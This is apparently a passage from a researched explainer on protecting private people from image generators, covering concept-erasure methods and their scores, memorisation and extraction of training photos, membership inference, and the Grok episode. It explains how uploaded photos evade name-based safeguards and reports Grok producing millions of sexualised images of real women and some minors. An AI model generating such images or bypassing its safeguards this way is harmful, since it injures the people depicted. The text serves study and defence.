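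Gandikota and other colleagues followed it in 2024 with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which needs no retraining. It edits the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. Each layer contains matrices, or grids of weights, that convert the text vectors into signals for the picture. Let W_old be one of these matrices before the edit and W the same matrix afterwards. UCE chooses the W that minimises

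Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the names to erase. Each cᵢ is the vector for one of these names, and vᵢ* is the new signal it should produce. This is often the old signal for a broader phrase such as "a person", which researchers call the anchor. The second sum covers the names to keep. Each cⱼ is the vector for one of these names, and its signal should stay the same. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared length of the difference, so larger errors count for more.

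This is a least-squares problem, which has a direct solution:

W = (Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and the ⁻¹ denotes a matrix inverse, which exists if the vectors together cover every direction. One calculation per matrix replaces hundreds or thousands of training steps. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* that UCE took 2.1 seconds to edit out 100 celebrities, while ESD took half an hour.

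Both formulas work only if c already produces the face to be erased. The classmate's name most likely produces a stranger's face. ESD would train the model to avoid generating that stranger, and UCE would replace the stranger with some other generic person. Neither calculation includes the classmate's own face, so neither method could make the model less able to depict her.

### Where the change sits

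In the 2026 version of *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues traced which parts of a model are responsible for erasing a concept. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then copied the 16 edited cross-attention units into the original model one at a time and measured how much each weakened the concept. They repeated this for about 300 concepts. For celebrities, a few units accounted for most of the effect, while for objects and artistic styles it was spread across more units. Celebrities were also easier to erase thoroughly, whichever anchor concept replaced them. The test covered only cross-attention, so it can't show what the rest of the network still holds about a face.

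Sun and colleagues tested how different changes to the cross-attention weights affect what a model draws. When they halved the weights, the model still drew a normal cat for the word "cat". When they rotated all the columns of a matrix together, it drew something else. When they rotated each column separately, picture quality collapsed. They concluded that a concept depends mainly on the direction of the columns, and that the angles between them keep the model working in general. A single word is weak evidence for this, but the method they built on it, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), did well in larger tests. OCE multiplies the old matrix by a rotation, whereas UCE adds a correction to it.

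Erasing a celebrity's name from a model doesn't necessarily remove the face. Chatthee and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers recovered concepts a model had supposedly lost.

### Damage to people who were not erased

The same matrix handles every name, so if two actors have similar name vectors, an edit that changes the signal for one will also change it for the other, unless the second is on the list of names to keep. Chatthee and colleagues found that methods could do well on ordinary captions and still damage images for closely related names, such as Will Smith when the target was Barack Obama. They describe this problem as unsolved.

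Sun and colleagues measured the damage by erasing 10, 50 or 100 celebrities from a model and then asking it for 100 others. Before any edit, a celebrity detector recognised the others in 97.51% of images. After ESD erased ten people, that fell to 34.86%. After UCE erased ten, the detector recognised the others in 90.89% of images and the erased people in only 2.45%. When UCE erased 100, however, the detector recognised the others in 76.79% of images and the erased people in 58.67%. Sun and colleagues explain that redirecting many names at once places conflicting demands on the same weights.

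Several recent methods try to remove less. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, start from the observation that the signal for a celebrity's name contains much that all faces share. Their method, CARE, estimates the shared part from a few other concepts and avoids removing it. Let t be the celebrity's signal, let the M rows of a matrix B be the signals for the concepts to keep, and let I be the identity matrix. CARE removes the part of a prompt's signal that lies along

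d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

The positive number γ controls the trade-off between erasing the celebrity and protecting the shared part of the signal. If γ is very large, d points the same way as t, and the method removes the whole signal, including the shared part. If γ is too small, the method protects so much of the signal that it fails to erase the celebrity. At γ = 0.05, for example, Bruce Lee's pictures matched his name almost as well as before the edit.

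At a better setting, Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee and checked pictures of four other celebrities using FID, a statistical distance between the edited model's pictures and the original model's. The four scored between 3.29 and 5.89 under CARE, compared with 68.83 to 75.05 under MACE, a 2024 method for erasing many concepts at once. The MACE figures come from an earlier paper and may overstate the harm to the other celebrities. For three of the four, the pictures still matched the prompts about as well as the original model's did. An edit can raise the FID by changing the pose, background or lighting while leaving the person recognisable.

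A harder test puts the erased person and someone else in one picture. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) reports results for images requested of two named celebrities after one had been erased (Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk or Bill Clinton). The paper's method, NLCE, weakens the target's signal, finds the regions of the picture where traces remain, and clears only those. With NLCE, a detector still recognised the other celebrity in 93.33% to 96.67% of cases, and the target in at most 1.33%. With one version of ESD, it recognised the other celebrity in only 14.67% to 39.33%. GLoCE, an earlier method that also edits by region, did about as well as NLCE, so the advantage probably comes from confining the edit to part of the picture.

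In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) erased ten celebrities at once, using prompts that described them in everyday situations, such as waving or smiling, instead of the bare name. They had an AI model rate how closely the resulting images resembled the real people and converted the ratings to percentages. Adding the varied prompts to the erasure method ESD lowered the erased celebrities' score from 11.78 to 5.50 and raised that of 15 other celebrities from 31.68 to 46.15. With another method, UCE, the erased celebrities' score fell from 4.48 to 2.83, but depictions of the other celebrities also got worse, with their score falling from 31.42 to 24.40.

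Erasing a celebrity is harder in video because the face has to disappear from every frame while the rest of the scene stays consistent. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. It compares activity from prompts with and without a celebrity to find the features that respond to that person more than to the background or to any other celebrity in the test. It then uses those features to locate the face at each step and applies the edit only there.

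Wang and colleagues tested erasure on five public figures, including Donald Trump and Taylor Swift, in two video models. After erasure, a detector still recognised the target in 8.00% of cases on CogVideoX-5B and 19.20% on HunyuanVideo. It recognised the other four people in 58.60% and 61.50% of cases respectively, close to or better than the results of competing methods. One competitor, VideoEraser, removed Trump more completely, leaving him recognisable in 3.00% of cases, but the other four were recognisable in only 52.10%.

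These refinements rely on fame even more than the earlier methods did. Pham and colleagues kept only the prompts from which the original model consistently produced the celebrity, and no prompt with the classmate's name would pass that check. EraseSAE looks for features that respond to only one person, and a model would have no such features for someone it has never learned. To choose which concepts NLCE protects, Shi and colleagues start with a large pool, such as Wikipedia titles, and drop those with few page views.

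CARE and NLCE also intervene while the model generates a picture, which suits a hosted provider better than a developer who releases weights. Chatthee and colleagues excluded methods with removable parts from their comparison because anyone with full access to the model can remove them. When NLCE has several people to erase, it first checks which of them the prompt mentions by matching words and comparing meanings, a step that works much like a blocklist.

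### A score that only works for celebrities

Erasure benchmarks usually combine two results from a celebrity detector. One is Acc_e, the share of images in which the detector still recognises the erased people when the prompt names them. The other is Acc_s, the share in which it recognises people who should have stayed. A good method has a low Acc_e and a high Acc_s, and the usual score is the harmonic mean of 1 − Acc_e and Acc_s:

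H = 2 / [(1 − Acc_e)⁻¹ + (Acc_s)⁻¹]

If the detector recognises the erased film star in 4% of images and the other celebrities in 85%, H is the harmonic mean of 0.96 and 0.85, which is 2 / (1/0.96 + 1/0.85), or about 0.90. A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a method can't score well by ruining every face or by leaving the model unchanged. The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for 100 erased celebrities, with H on a scale from 0 to 1.

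| Method | Erased people still recognised (Acc_e) | Other people recognised (Acc_s) | H | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.17% | 97.51% | 0.02 | none |
| ESD | 18.84% | 24.16% | 0.37 | 1,800 s |
| UCE | 58.67% | 76.79% | 0.54 | 2.1 s |
| MACE | 8.02% | 91.60% | 0.92 | 1,800 s |
| OCE | 3.44% | 94.42% | 0.95 | 4.3 s |

The score H can hide a trade-off between erasing some celebrities and keeping others. Zhang and colleagues' method, SELECT, picks a separate anchor for each celebrity, something of the same kind as the target but without the target's defining features. They tested it on 200 celebrities, erasing one group and keeping the other, and compared it with the fixed anchor "a person". With an existing method called SPEED, SELECT lowered Acc_e from 24.2% to 12.7% and barely changed Acc_s, so H rose from 0.82 to 0.88. With MACE, it lowered Acc_e from 2.49% to 1.57%, but Acc_s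 also fell, from 79.02% to 76.88%, and H dropped from 0.87 to 0.86. Someone who cares most about the erased people might still prefer SELECT with MACE.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. MACE scores 0.92 in Sun and colleagues' test and 0.87 in Zhang and colleagues', although both used the same detector and the same image model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, which dates from 2022. Sun and colleagues also show example pictures from a newer model, FLUX.1, after erasing Elon Musk, but their table of celebrity results covers only Stable Diffusion v1.4.

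The score does not work for a private person. Suppose a developer claims to have erased the classmate and runs the same benchmark. The detector can recognise only the celebrities it was trained on, so it never identifies her, and Acc_e is 0 before the developer does anything. If Acc_s is again 0.85, H is 2 / (1 + 1/0.85), or about 0.92. That is higher than the film star's 0.90, even though the classmate has received no protection.

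The developer would score even higher on the benchmark by leaving the model unedited. The unedited model in Sun and colleagues' test has an Acc_s of 97.51%. With an Acc_e of 0, this gives an H of about 0.99, higher than any method in the table achieved for real celebrities.

A different detector would not solve this, because the prompts would still contain only the classmate's name. Face-comparison software could check the pictures against her own photos, but the resemblance would be low both before and after the edit. To measure any protection for her, researchers would have to start from a request that produces her likeness, which means using her photographs.

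### Could erasure start from photographs?

Photographs could in principle supply the missing vector. Textual inversion starts with a few pictures of a subject and adjusts a vector until the model draws that subject when given the vector in place of a word. A provider could apply it to photos the classmate supplies, then use the resulting vector as c in ESD or UCE.

Chatthee and colleagues describe SUMA, a method that already uses textual inversion for erasure. It aligns the final vector for a concept with one from earlier in the same search, when the vector still represented something more general. The two vectors are usually close, so the erasure needs only small changes to the model's weights and does less damage to other concepts. But sometimes the early vector already resembles the target, and the erasure is weak. SUMA's celebrity tests covered three white male public figures, so they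 don't show whether the method would work for someone the model has never learned.

Even a successful edit might not protect the classmate. Erasing a film star works because users reach the erased vector by typing her name, but nobody would reach the vector found from the classmate's photos that way. Someone who wants the classmate's likeness would attach a photo or make a personal fine-tune, which can add a face after the erasure. The edit would help only if it also worked against those methods.

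UCE's formula gives limited grounds for expecting the edit to cover other photos of the same woman. The edit sets a new signal for one vector and also shifts the signals for vectors that point in similar directions. But a search using other photos of her may end at a vector some distance away, and a generator that takes a reference photo may not pass it through the text vectors. An edit broad enough to cover every picture of her would probably also affect people who look like her. Celebrity erasure has the same trade-off, but nobody could list all of a private person's lookalikes to protect them from the edit.

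The published timings are all for erasing names. Upman and colleagues report that erasing ten concepts and generating ten images took 72,867 seconds, or about two hours per concept, with SPM, an older method that trains a small module for each concept. The same task took 544 seconds with MACE and 22 with CARE. OCE erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. At these rates, erasing the names of a school's 1,000 pupils would take 84 days of computing with SPM, 15 hours with MACE and less than a minute with OCE.

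Erasure from photographs would take longer, because the provider would also have to run a separate vector search for each pupil. The estimates also rely on the assumptions that time grows in proportion to the number of people and that the edits don't interfere with one another. UCE's results got much worse between ten and 100 celebrities, so the second assumption is doubtful for a whole school and even more doubtful for a country.

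A fair test of the idea would keep some of each volunteer's photos out of the erasure. Before and after the edit, researchers would use those photos to request ordinary pictures of the volunteer, both by giving them to the model as reference photos and by fine-tuning it on them. Face-comparison software and people who know the volunteer would then judge the likeness. Researchers would also need to test siblings and other lookalikes to see whether the edit had changed their faces by mistake.

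## Do models memorise private people from their training data?

A model that has never learned the classmate's name may still have trained on one of her photos, and if it memorised that photo, it could reproduce it almost exactly. Memorisation is the main exception to the rule that image models don't learn what private people look like.

In the podcast with DiResta and colleagues, Redmiles says computer scientists have concentrated on recovering exact training pictures, partly because they can define that problem mathematically. She worries more about whether a model can produce an identifiable version of someone. A model that has only memorised the classmate's school portrait can reproduce it, with the same pose, clothes and background, but can't put her in a new scene.

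### How researchers recovered training pictures

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, carried out the best-known test. They needed a rule for deciding when a generated picture was a copy. If two pictures a and b each consist of d numbers between 0 and 1, the distance between them is

ℓ(a, b) = √(Σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Identical pictures have a distance of 0. The researchers counted a generated picture as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training picture. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. A generated portrait of Barack Obama was easy to recognise but more than 0.3 away from every training picture, so it was a new picture of him rather than a copy.

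The main test used Stable Diffusion v1.4, which was trained on 160 million pictures. The researchers chose the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in the training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical despite starting from different noise, the model was probably repeating something it had memorised, so the researchers compared the result with the training data.

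The researchers found 94 copies by distance and 13 more by eye, which makes 107, although the paper gives the total as 109. With either total, the model returned a copy for only about one caption in 3,200, even though the researchers had chosen the pictures most likely to yield one.

A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the copies, or about 63 pictures. The researchers published examples only of public figures, to avoid exposing anyone else, and their breakdown doesn't separate famous people from private ones. The test also assumed that the searcher already knew the captions, and recovering the same pictures without them would have been harder.

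### Why repetition matters

Each time training repeats a picture and its caption, the network can reduce its error on that pair a little more. After enough repetitions, reproducing the picture may give the lowest error. Most of the copies found in Stable Diffusion's output had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the search began with repeated pictures and so was unlikely to find many others.

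*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that models copied most when both the picture and its caption were repeated, and that varying the captions slowed memorisation considerably. Longer training can have a similar effect to duplication because the model sees each picture more often. Without duplicates, the pictures that models memorised tended to have a simple structure. A school portrait against a plain background may therefore be at more risk than a crowded party photo, though the paper's experiments didn't test this directly.

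Google's Imagen, a larger model, copied more. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 of the 1,000 most repeated pictures in its training data. They also tried the 500 pictures that differed most from the rest and recovered three, each of which appeared only once. The same approach recovered none of 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion. For private people, those three copies are more worrying than the 109, because a private photo is much more likely to appear once in a dataset than 100 times.

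In a controlled experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. They recovered 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5% of the collection. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the memorised pictures were almost the same across models. This suggests that some pictures are easier to memorise because of their content or their place in the dataset.

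More recent research looks inside the model for the cause of memorisation. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation and supports it with experiments. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points to the vectors from CLIP, the network that encodes Stable Diffusion's prompts. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes strengthening the role of the text to reduce memorisation.

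Researchers also disagree about where a model stores a memorised picture. An earlier study, *Finding NeMo*, tried to locate the neurons responsible, but a later title of *Finding DoRI* (2025) states that memorisation "is not local". If so, switching off a few neurons may not be enough to remove the classmate's portrait. *Finding DoRI* also treats removing a memorised picture as fundamentally different from concept erasure, which targets a whole subject.

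Stable Diffusion v1.4 and Imagen both date from 2022, so their results don't show how often current generators copy training images. Newer models could copy less if their developers removed duplicates, or more if they are larger and trained longer.

### Private people in web-scraped datasets

Private people appear in training datasets, often in pictures that they or their families would never have expected a developer to use. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding personal photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials* (Roytburg, 2024) reports at least 170 links to such photos and personal details.

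A month later, the same researcher had found 190 photos of Australian children, Scripps News reported. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. She had examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 6,000 entries. Her count can be scaled up to the whole dataset only if she picked those entries at random.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random 0.1% sample of DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs. CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default. To find out how many it missed, the researchers ran a second face detector on 100,000 pictures and checked the 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people. The researchers estimated that, across the whole dataset, the program leaves between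 100 and 119 million pictures of people unblurred.

Most of these faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so they would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 showed children. The audit also found passports, driving licences and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Hong and colleagues estimated that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 résumés of people with a public online presence.

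A model can't necessarily draw these people by name just because they are in its training data. In the same sample, Hong and colleagues found 45,829 celebrity names in about 113,000 entries, or 2.5 entries per name. The full dataset would have about 2,500 per name on average, although the most famous people would have far more. Someone whose résumé appears once or twice has far fewer than the several hundred captioned pictures that Verma and colleagues estimated a model needs.

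People have little control over this material, even when it is medical. Nasr and colleagues note that LAION's data includes several patients' medical images, which someone had released by mistake. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, because the dataset contains only links.

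### What happened to the children's photos

LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, confirmed on 1 June 2024 that the dataset contained the Brazilian children's photos and promised to remove them. Human Rights Watch told a United Nations committee that LAION had not confirmed the removal by 16 August. In early September, Human Rights Watch announced that the photos were gone. The headline of that update refers to 720 Australian and Brazilian children.

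LAION had already taken the dataset offline in December 2023, after a researcher found CSAM in it. In August 2024, it released a new version without the links to the material he had detected.

Neither removal changed the models that developers had already trained. Human Rights Watch said that these models "cannot forget" the children's photos, but the models may not have memorised the photos in the first place.

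The two organisations also disagreed about how often models leak such pictures. Human Rights Watch called AI models "notorious for leaking private information", while LAION disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. Nasr and colleagues had already recovered nearly identical portraits from Stable Diffusion, so LAION was wrong to rule it out. But they had to generate 175 million images to find about 109 copies, which does not suggest that such leaks are routine.

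### Can people find out whether a model used their photos?

Membership inference tests whether a particular picture was in a model's training data. The simplest method adds noise to the picture and measures how accurately the model estimates that noise. Models usually make smaller errors on pictures they trained on. A stronger method, called LiRA, trains two groups of comparison models, one with the picture and one without it. It then checks whether the tested model's error is closer to the errors of the first group or the second.

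Nasr and colleagues tested LiRA on their CIFAR-10 models. It identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. When they averaged over repeated measurements and mirrored copies of each picture, LiRA identified 44% while wrongly flagging 0.1%.

A test with a low error rate can still mislead people if few of the tested photos were in the training data. Suppose 100,000 people each test one photo, and the developer trained the model on 1,000 of those photos.

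| Setting | Used photos flagged | Unused photos flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% found, 1% false alarms | 710 | 990 | 42% |
| 44% found, 0.1% false alarms | 440 | 99 | 82% |

With the first setting, most people who got a positive result would be wrong to think the developer had used their photo. The second setting is more reliable but misses 560 of the 1,000 photos.

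The classmate couldn't realistically run such a test on a large generator. LiRA needs several comparison models and direct access to the model being tested, which hosted providers don't normally give. Training even one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, according to Nasr and colleagues. They also found that the attack became more accurate as the CIFAR-10 models improved. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it identified 7% of the training pictures early in training and nearly all of them by the end.

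Identity inference tests whether the developer used any picture of a particular person. This would suit the classmate better, because she may not know which of her photos ended up in a dataset. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes examining how well a model reconstructs photos of the person and how its errors vary with the noise level. The method's accuracy depends partly on how many photos are available and whether part of the face is covered.

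The researchers tested it on models trained on collections of faces, so their error rates may not apply to a general generator trained on billions of varied pictures. A positive result would also show only that a developer had used her photos, not that the model can depict her.

### A generator trained only on patients

*FaceKit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a research toolkit for studying rare genetic diseases. It includes a generator trained on 4,559 photographs of patients from 50 disease groups. Given the name of a disease, the generator produces an invented face with features typical of that disease. The risk is that a supposedly invented face might belong to one of the patients in the training data.

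Face-recognition software alone can't establish whether a model has memorised a private person. Mai and colleagues describe a study that used a similarity threshold to match synthetic faces to real people in the training data. Reviewers found that some matches showed no visible face, and they disagreed about whether others were similar. People with the same genetic disease often look alike, which makes false matches even more likely.

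Chen and colleagues therefore measured how often real patients resemble one another by chance. They trained a second generator of the same design on 3,602 photographs and set aside 957 photographs of other patients. They chose a threshold at which 1% of the set-aside photographs would count as a match for someone in the training data. If the generator were copying patients, more than 1% of its faces should match. Only six to eight of the 4,746 generated faces did (0.13% to 0.17%), depending on which of three recognition systems they used. The generated faces also matched less often than the set-aside photographs at four looser thresholds.

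This is good evidence that the generator rarely copies patients' faces, but it doesn't rule out weaker resemblance. The recognition systems tended to separate generated faces from real ones, which could have lowered the number of matches. One of the three systems also rated the generated faces as slightly closer to the training patients overall. The results for the four smallest disease groups, with 13 to 19 training patients each, were too uncertain to rule out a problem.

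Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their audit has limits. They tested the second generator, not the one they released, because the released one had trained on every available photograph. The audit also offers no formal guarantee against better recognition software. FaceKit's generator is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Nasr and colleagues found that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as such networks, so a diffusion model trained on the same patients would need its own audit.

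### What the remedies can do

Deduplication, which removes repeated pictures before training, targets the best-documented cause of copying. It has to compare the pictures themselves to work well, because the same photo may appear at several web addresses. Hong and colleagues found that 20 of the 168 résumés they had verified appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Deduplication would not have prevented the three copies that Imagen made of pictures that appeared only once in its training data. It also would not stop a model from learning what a film star looks like, because the star's thousands of portraits are mostly different pictures.

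Blurring faces, if it worked, would protect people even if a model copied a picture. In CommonPool, the blurring misses many faces and leaves names in the captions, and anyone downloading the dataset can easily turn it off. CommonPool's creators found that blurring made little difference to performance on their benchmarks, but they tested models that match pictures with text. A generator trained only on blurred faces would probably draw people badly, so its developers would have a strong reason to turn the blurring off.

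Removal on request helps only people who know that their photo is in a dataset. LAION once offered a search tool that let people look for their own pictures, but strangers could use it to look for those pictures too. LAION also argued that the most effective protection was for children and their guardians to take photos off the internet. Taking a photo down can keep it out of later downloads. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, although all had worked two years earlier. But people had already downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, and deleting a photo from one site doesn't delete copies elsewhere.

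The surest way to remove the photo's influence is to retrain the model on a dataset without it, but developers are unlikely to spend millions of dollars retraining for one request. A more realistic approach is to collect removal requests and apply them before training the next model.

### How much harm could memorisation explain?

Memorisation probably explains very little of the sexual imagery that people make of private individuals, because nudification creates a new picture rather than reproducing one from the training data. Someone who wants to abuse a classmate's likeness probably also has a photo of her already, and uploading it is far easier than trying to recover another from a model.

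Even if all of the 63 or so people in the memorised pictures found in Stable Diffusion had been private individuals, that number would be far smaller than the 12,615 requests for sexual images of non-celebrities that Cui and colleagues counted on one forum in about six weeks. The search could not have found every memorised picture, but it covered the ones most likely to have been memorised.

Some private people face a greater risk because their photos are intimate or medical. If others have reposted a woman's intimate photo hundreds of times with the same caption, it has the features that make copying most likely. A model could then reproduce it even after every website has taken it down.

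## Why do name-based protections miss an uploaded photograph?

An image editor can take a classmate's appearance from an uploaded photo, so the model doesn't need to have memorised what she looks like. Suppose a user uploads a photo of her and types "change her coat to a red one". This request is harmless, but a harmful one could also leave out her name, and name-based protections would then miss it.

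### How an editor keeps a face

A text-to-image generator starts from noise and a prompt, while an editor also receives the uploaded photo. *VIBE* (Alekseenko, Gordeev et al., 2026) describes how a small open-source editor uses that photo. An encoder compresses it into a grid of numbers, in the same format as the compressed picture from which the generator removes noise. The program stacks the two grids, so at every step, from pure noise to the finished picture, the network receives the numbers for each position in the noisy picture together with those for the same position in the photo.

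Other editors turn the photo into tokens, vectors that each describe a small part of it. Attention layers then relate parts of the new picture to parts of the photo. This takes more computing, so *Keep The Essentials* (2026) looked for tokens an editor could drop. Dropping tokens naively changed the appearance of a teddy bear and a wardrobe, but the paper's own method preserved the structure of the scene with 10% of the tokens. These examples show objects, so we can't tell from them how many tokens a face needs.

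The editor also has to identify what "her coat" refers to, which it can't do from the words alone. Alekseenko and colleagues therefore use a vision-language model, which processes the instruction and photo together and passes the result to the generator.

Training explains why the face survives. Each example consists of an original picture, an instruction and the picture that should result, and Alekseenko and colleagues used about 15 million of them. With r for the encoded original, the training error has the form

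‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, r, t, c)‖²

Here xₜ is a noisy version of the desired result, and c is the encoded instruction. (Many editors estimate a closely related quantity instead of the noise ε, but the argument is the same.) The desired result shows the same person as the original, so r contains accurate information about the face hidden by the noise. A network that uses this information makes smaller errors, so training favours one that carries the face over.

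A text-only model needs hundreds of captioned pictures to learn one person's face, while an editing model learns a general skill from pictures of many people and can apply it to a single photo of someone new.

Alekseenko and colleagues reinforced this skill by treating any unrequested change as a fault. They also checked their training examples with face embeddings, which are vectors that face-recognition software computes from photos. Two photos of the same person should give similar vectors, so a large difference suggests that the face has changed. An editor trained this way should change only the classmate's coat and leave her face, her hair and the street as they were. The unchanged surroundings may also help people at her school recognise her.

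Editors still make mistakes. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, tested several current systems on about 300 people and measured likeness as

s = cos(v, a)

where v is the embedding of the face in the new picture and a is an average embedding from several photos of the person. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Likeness suffered more when the researchers edited a picture repeatedly, when the face was small, when the photo was badly degraded, or when several people had to appear together. The researchers work for Phota Labs, whose own product did well in the test, so their ranking of products needs independent confirmation.

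Changing a coat once in a clear photo involves none of those difficulties. Ren and colleagues also point out that strangers may miss the subtle features that make a picture look like a particular person. For part of their evaluation, they accepted judgements only from the people depicted and those who knew them. The classmate's friends would also judge her picture from knowing her, and they would probably still recognise her despite a small drop in a similarity score.

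### Other ways to supply a face

Inpainting replaces a selected region of a picture with newly generated content. If a user selects a classmate's coat, the classmate's face is outside that region and stays essentially as the camera recorded it.

According to Mai and colleagues, early face-swapping programs located landmarks on the face and warped it to fit, while newer ones learn a representation of the face and adapt it to the scene's lighting. Mai and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which 70% of 155 face-swap services complied with requests for nude images.

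A face-embedding adapter is an add-on that feeds a representation of a face into the generator alongside the prompt. Once its developers have trained it on many people, it can work from a new person's photo without the extra training that a personal fine-tune requires. Ren and colleagues note that these adapters are tied to a particular model or architecture and mainly suit open-weight models.

### The red coat and the name-based protections

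The request "change her coat to a red one" matches no entry on a blocklist. A language model that checks the whole request would also find no reason to refuse it, since it concerns only a coat.

Concept erasure fails for a different reason. It acts on the vector for an erased name, but here the text vectors describe a coat, and the face enters through r. Even if a developer had erased a film star, a user could still generate her likeness by attaching her photo. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most erasure methods only on text prompts.

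After an image is generated, a provider can check it with a classifier for public figures, like the one OpenAI added to DALL·E 3. This may catch a film star even though nobody typed her name, but the classifier can't recognise a private individual such as a classmate.

These protections let the coat request through, as they should, but they would also let through a request to undress the classmate. Stopping that request would take a safeguard that doesn't depend on who is in the photo, such as one that checks the requested change or detects nudity in the result.

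### The Grok episode

In the winter of 2025–26, events on the social network X showed what can happen when such safeguards are weak. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account there. Users can ask it to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier report of the problem, a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok undressing women on X.

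In late December 2025, xAI introduced a Grok feature that let users edit online pictures of real people with simple written instructions, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Users asked Grok to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

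By 2 January, Grok had published pictures of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against xAI's own rules. The French government called the sexual content "clearly illegal", and some of the pictures later disappeared, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). xAI called the lapse "isolated" and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Musk warned that users who asked Grok for child sexual abuse material would face the same consequences as those who shared material made without AI.

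On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images. Two days later, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, although the change did not restrict what they could show.

X announced a broader, identity-independent safeguard on 14 January. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers too. X also promised to block all users from generating pictures of people in bikinis or underwear where such pictures are illegal, though AFP noted that it wasn't clear where that was.

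The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports suggesting that the block was not yet working. About a week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction also didn't cover Grok's own app and website.

Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had banned Grok by then. The Philippines said on 21 January that it was lifting its ban after xAI agreed to modify the tool for its market.

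### How many images did Grok make?

Three organisations estimated the extent of the problem. At the Times, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to identify sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used AI to help analyse a random sample of 20,000 posts. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, covered more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. The group published a follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), two weeks later.

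| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 Dec–1 Jan | People in minimal attire | 53% | none |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | 0.5% | 23,338 of 4.6 million |
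| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | People in minimal attire | under 10% | none |

The CCDH's period is two days longer than the Times's, which explains little of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million. If 65% of the Times's 4.4 million images were sexualised, the total would be about 2.9 million. Most of the difference must come from what each team counted and how. The Times counted only women and chose a conservative estimate. The CCDH also counted men and children, and it classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

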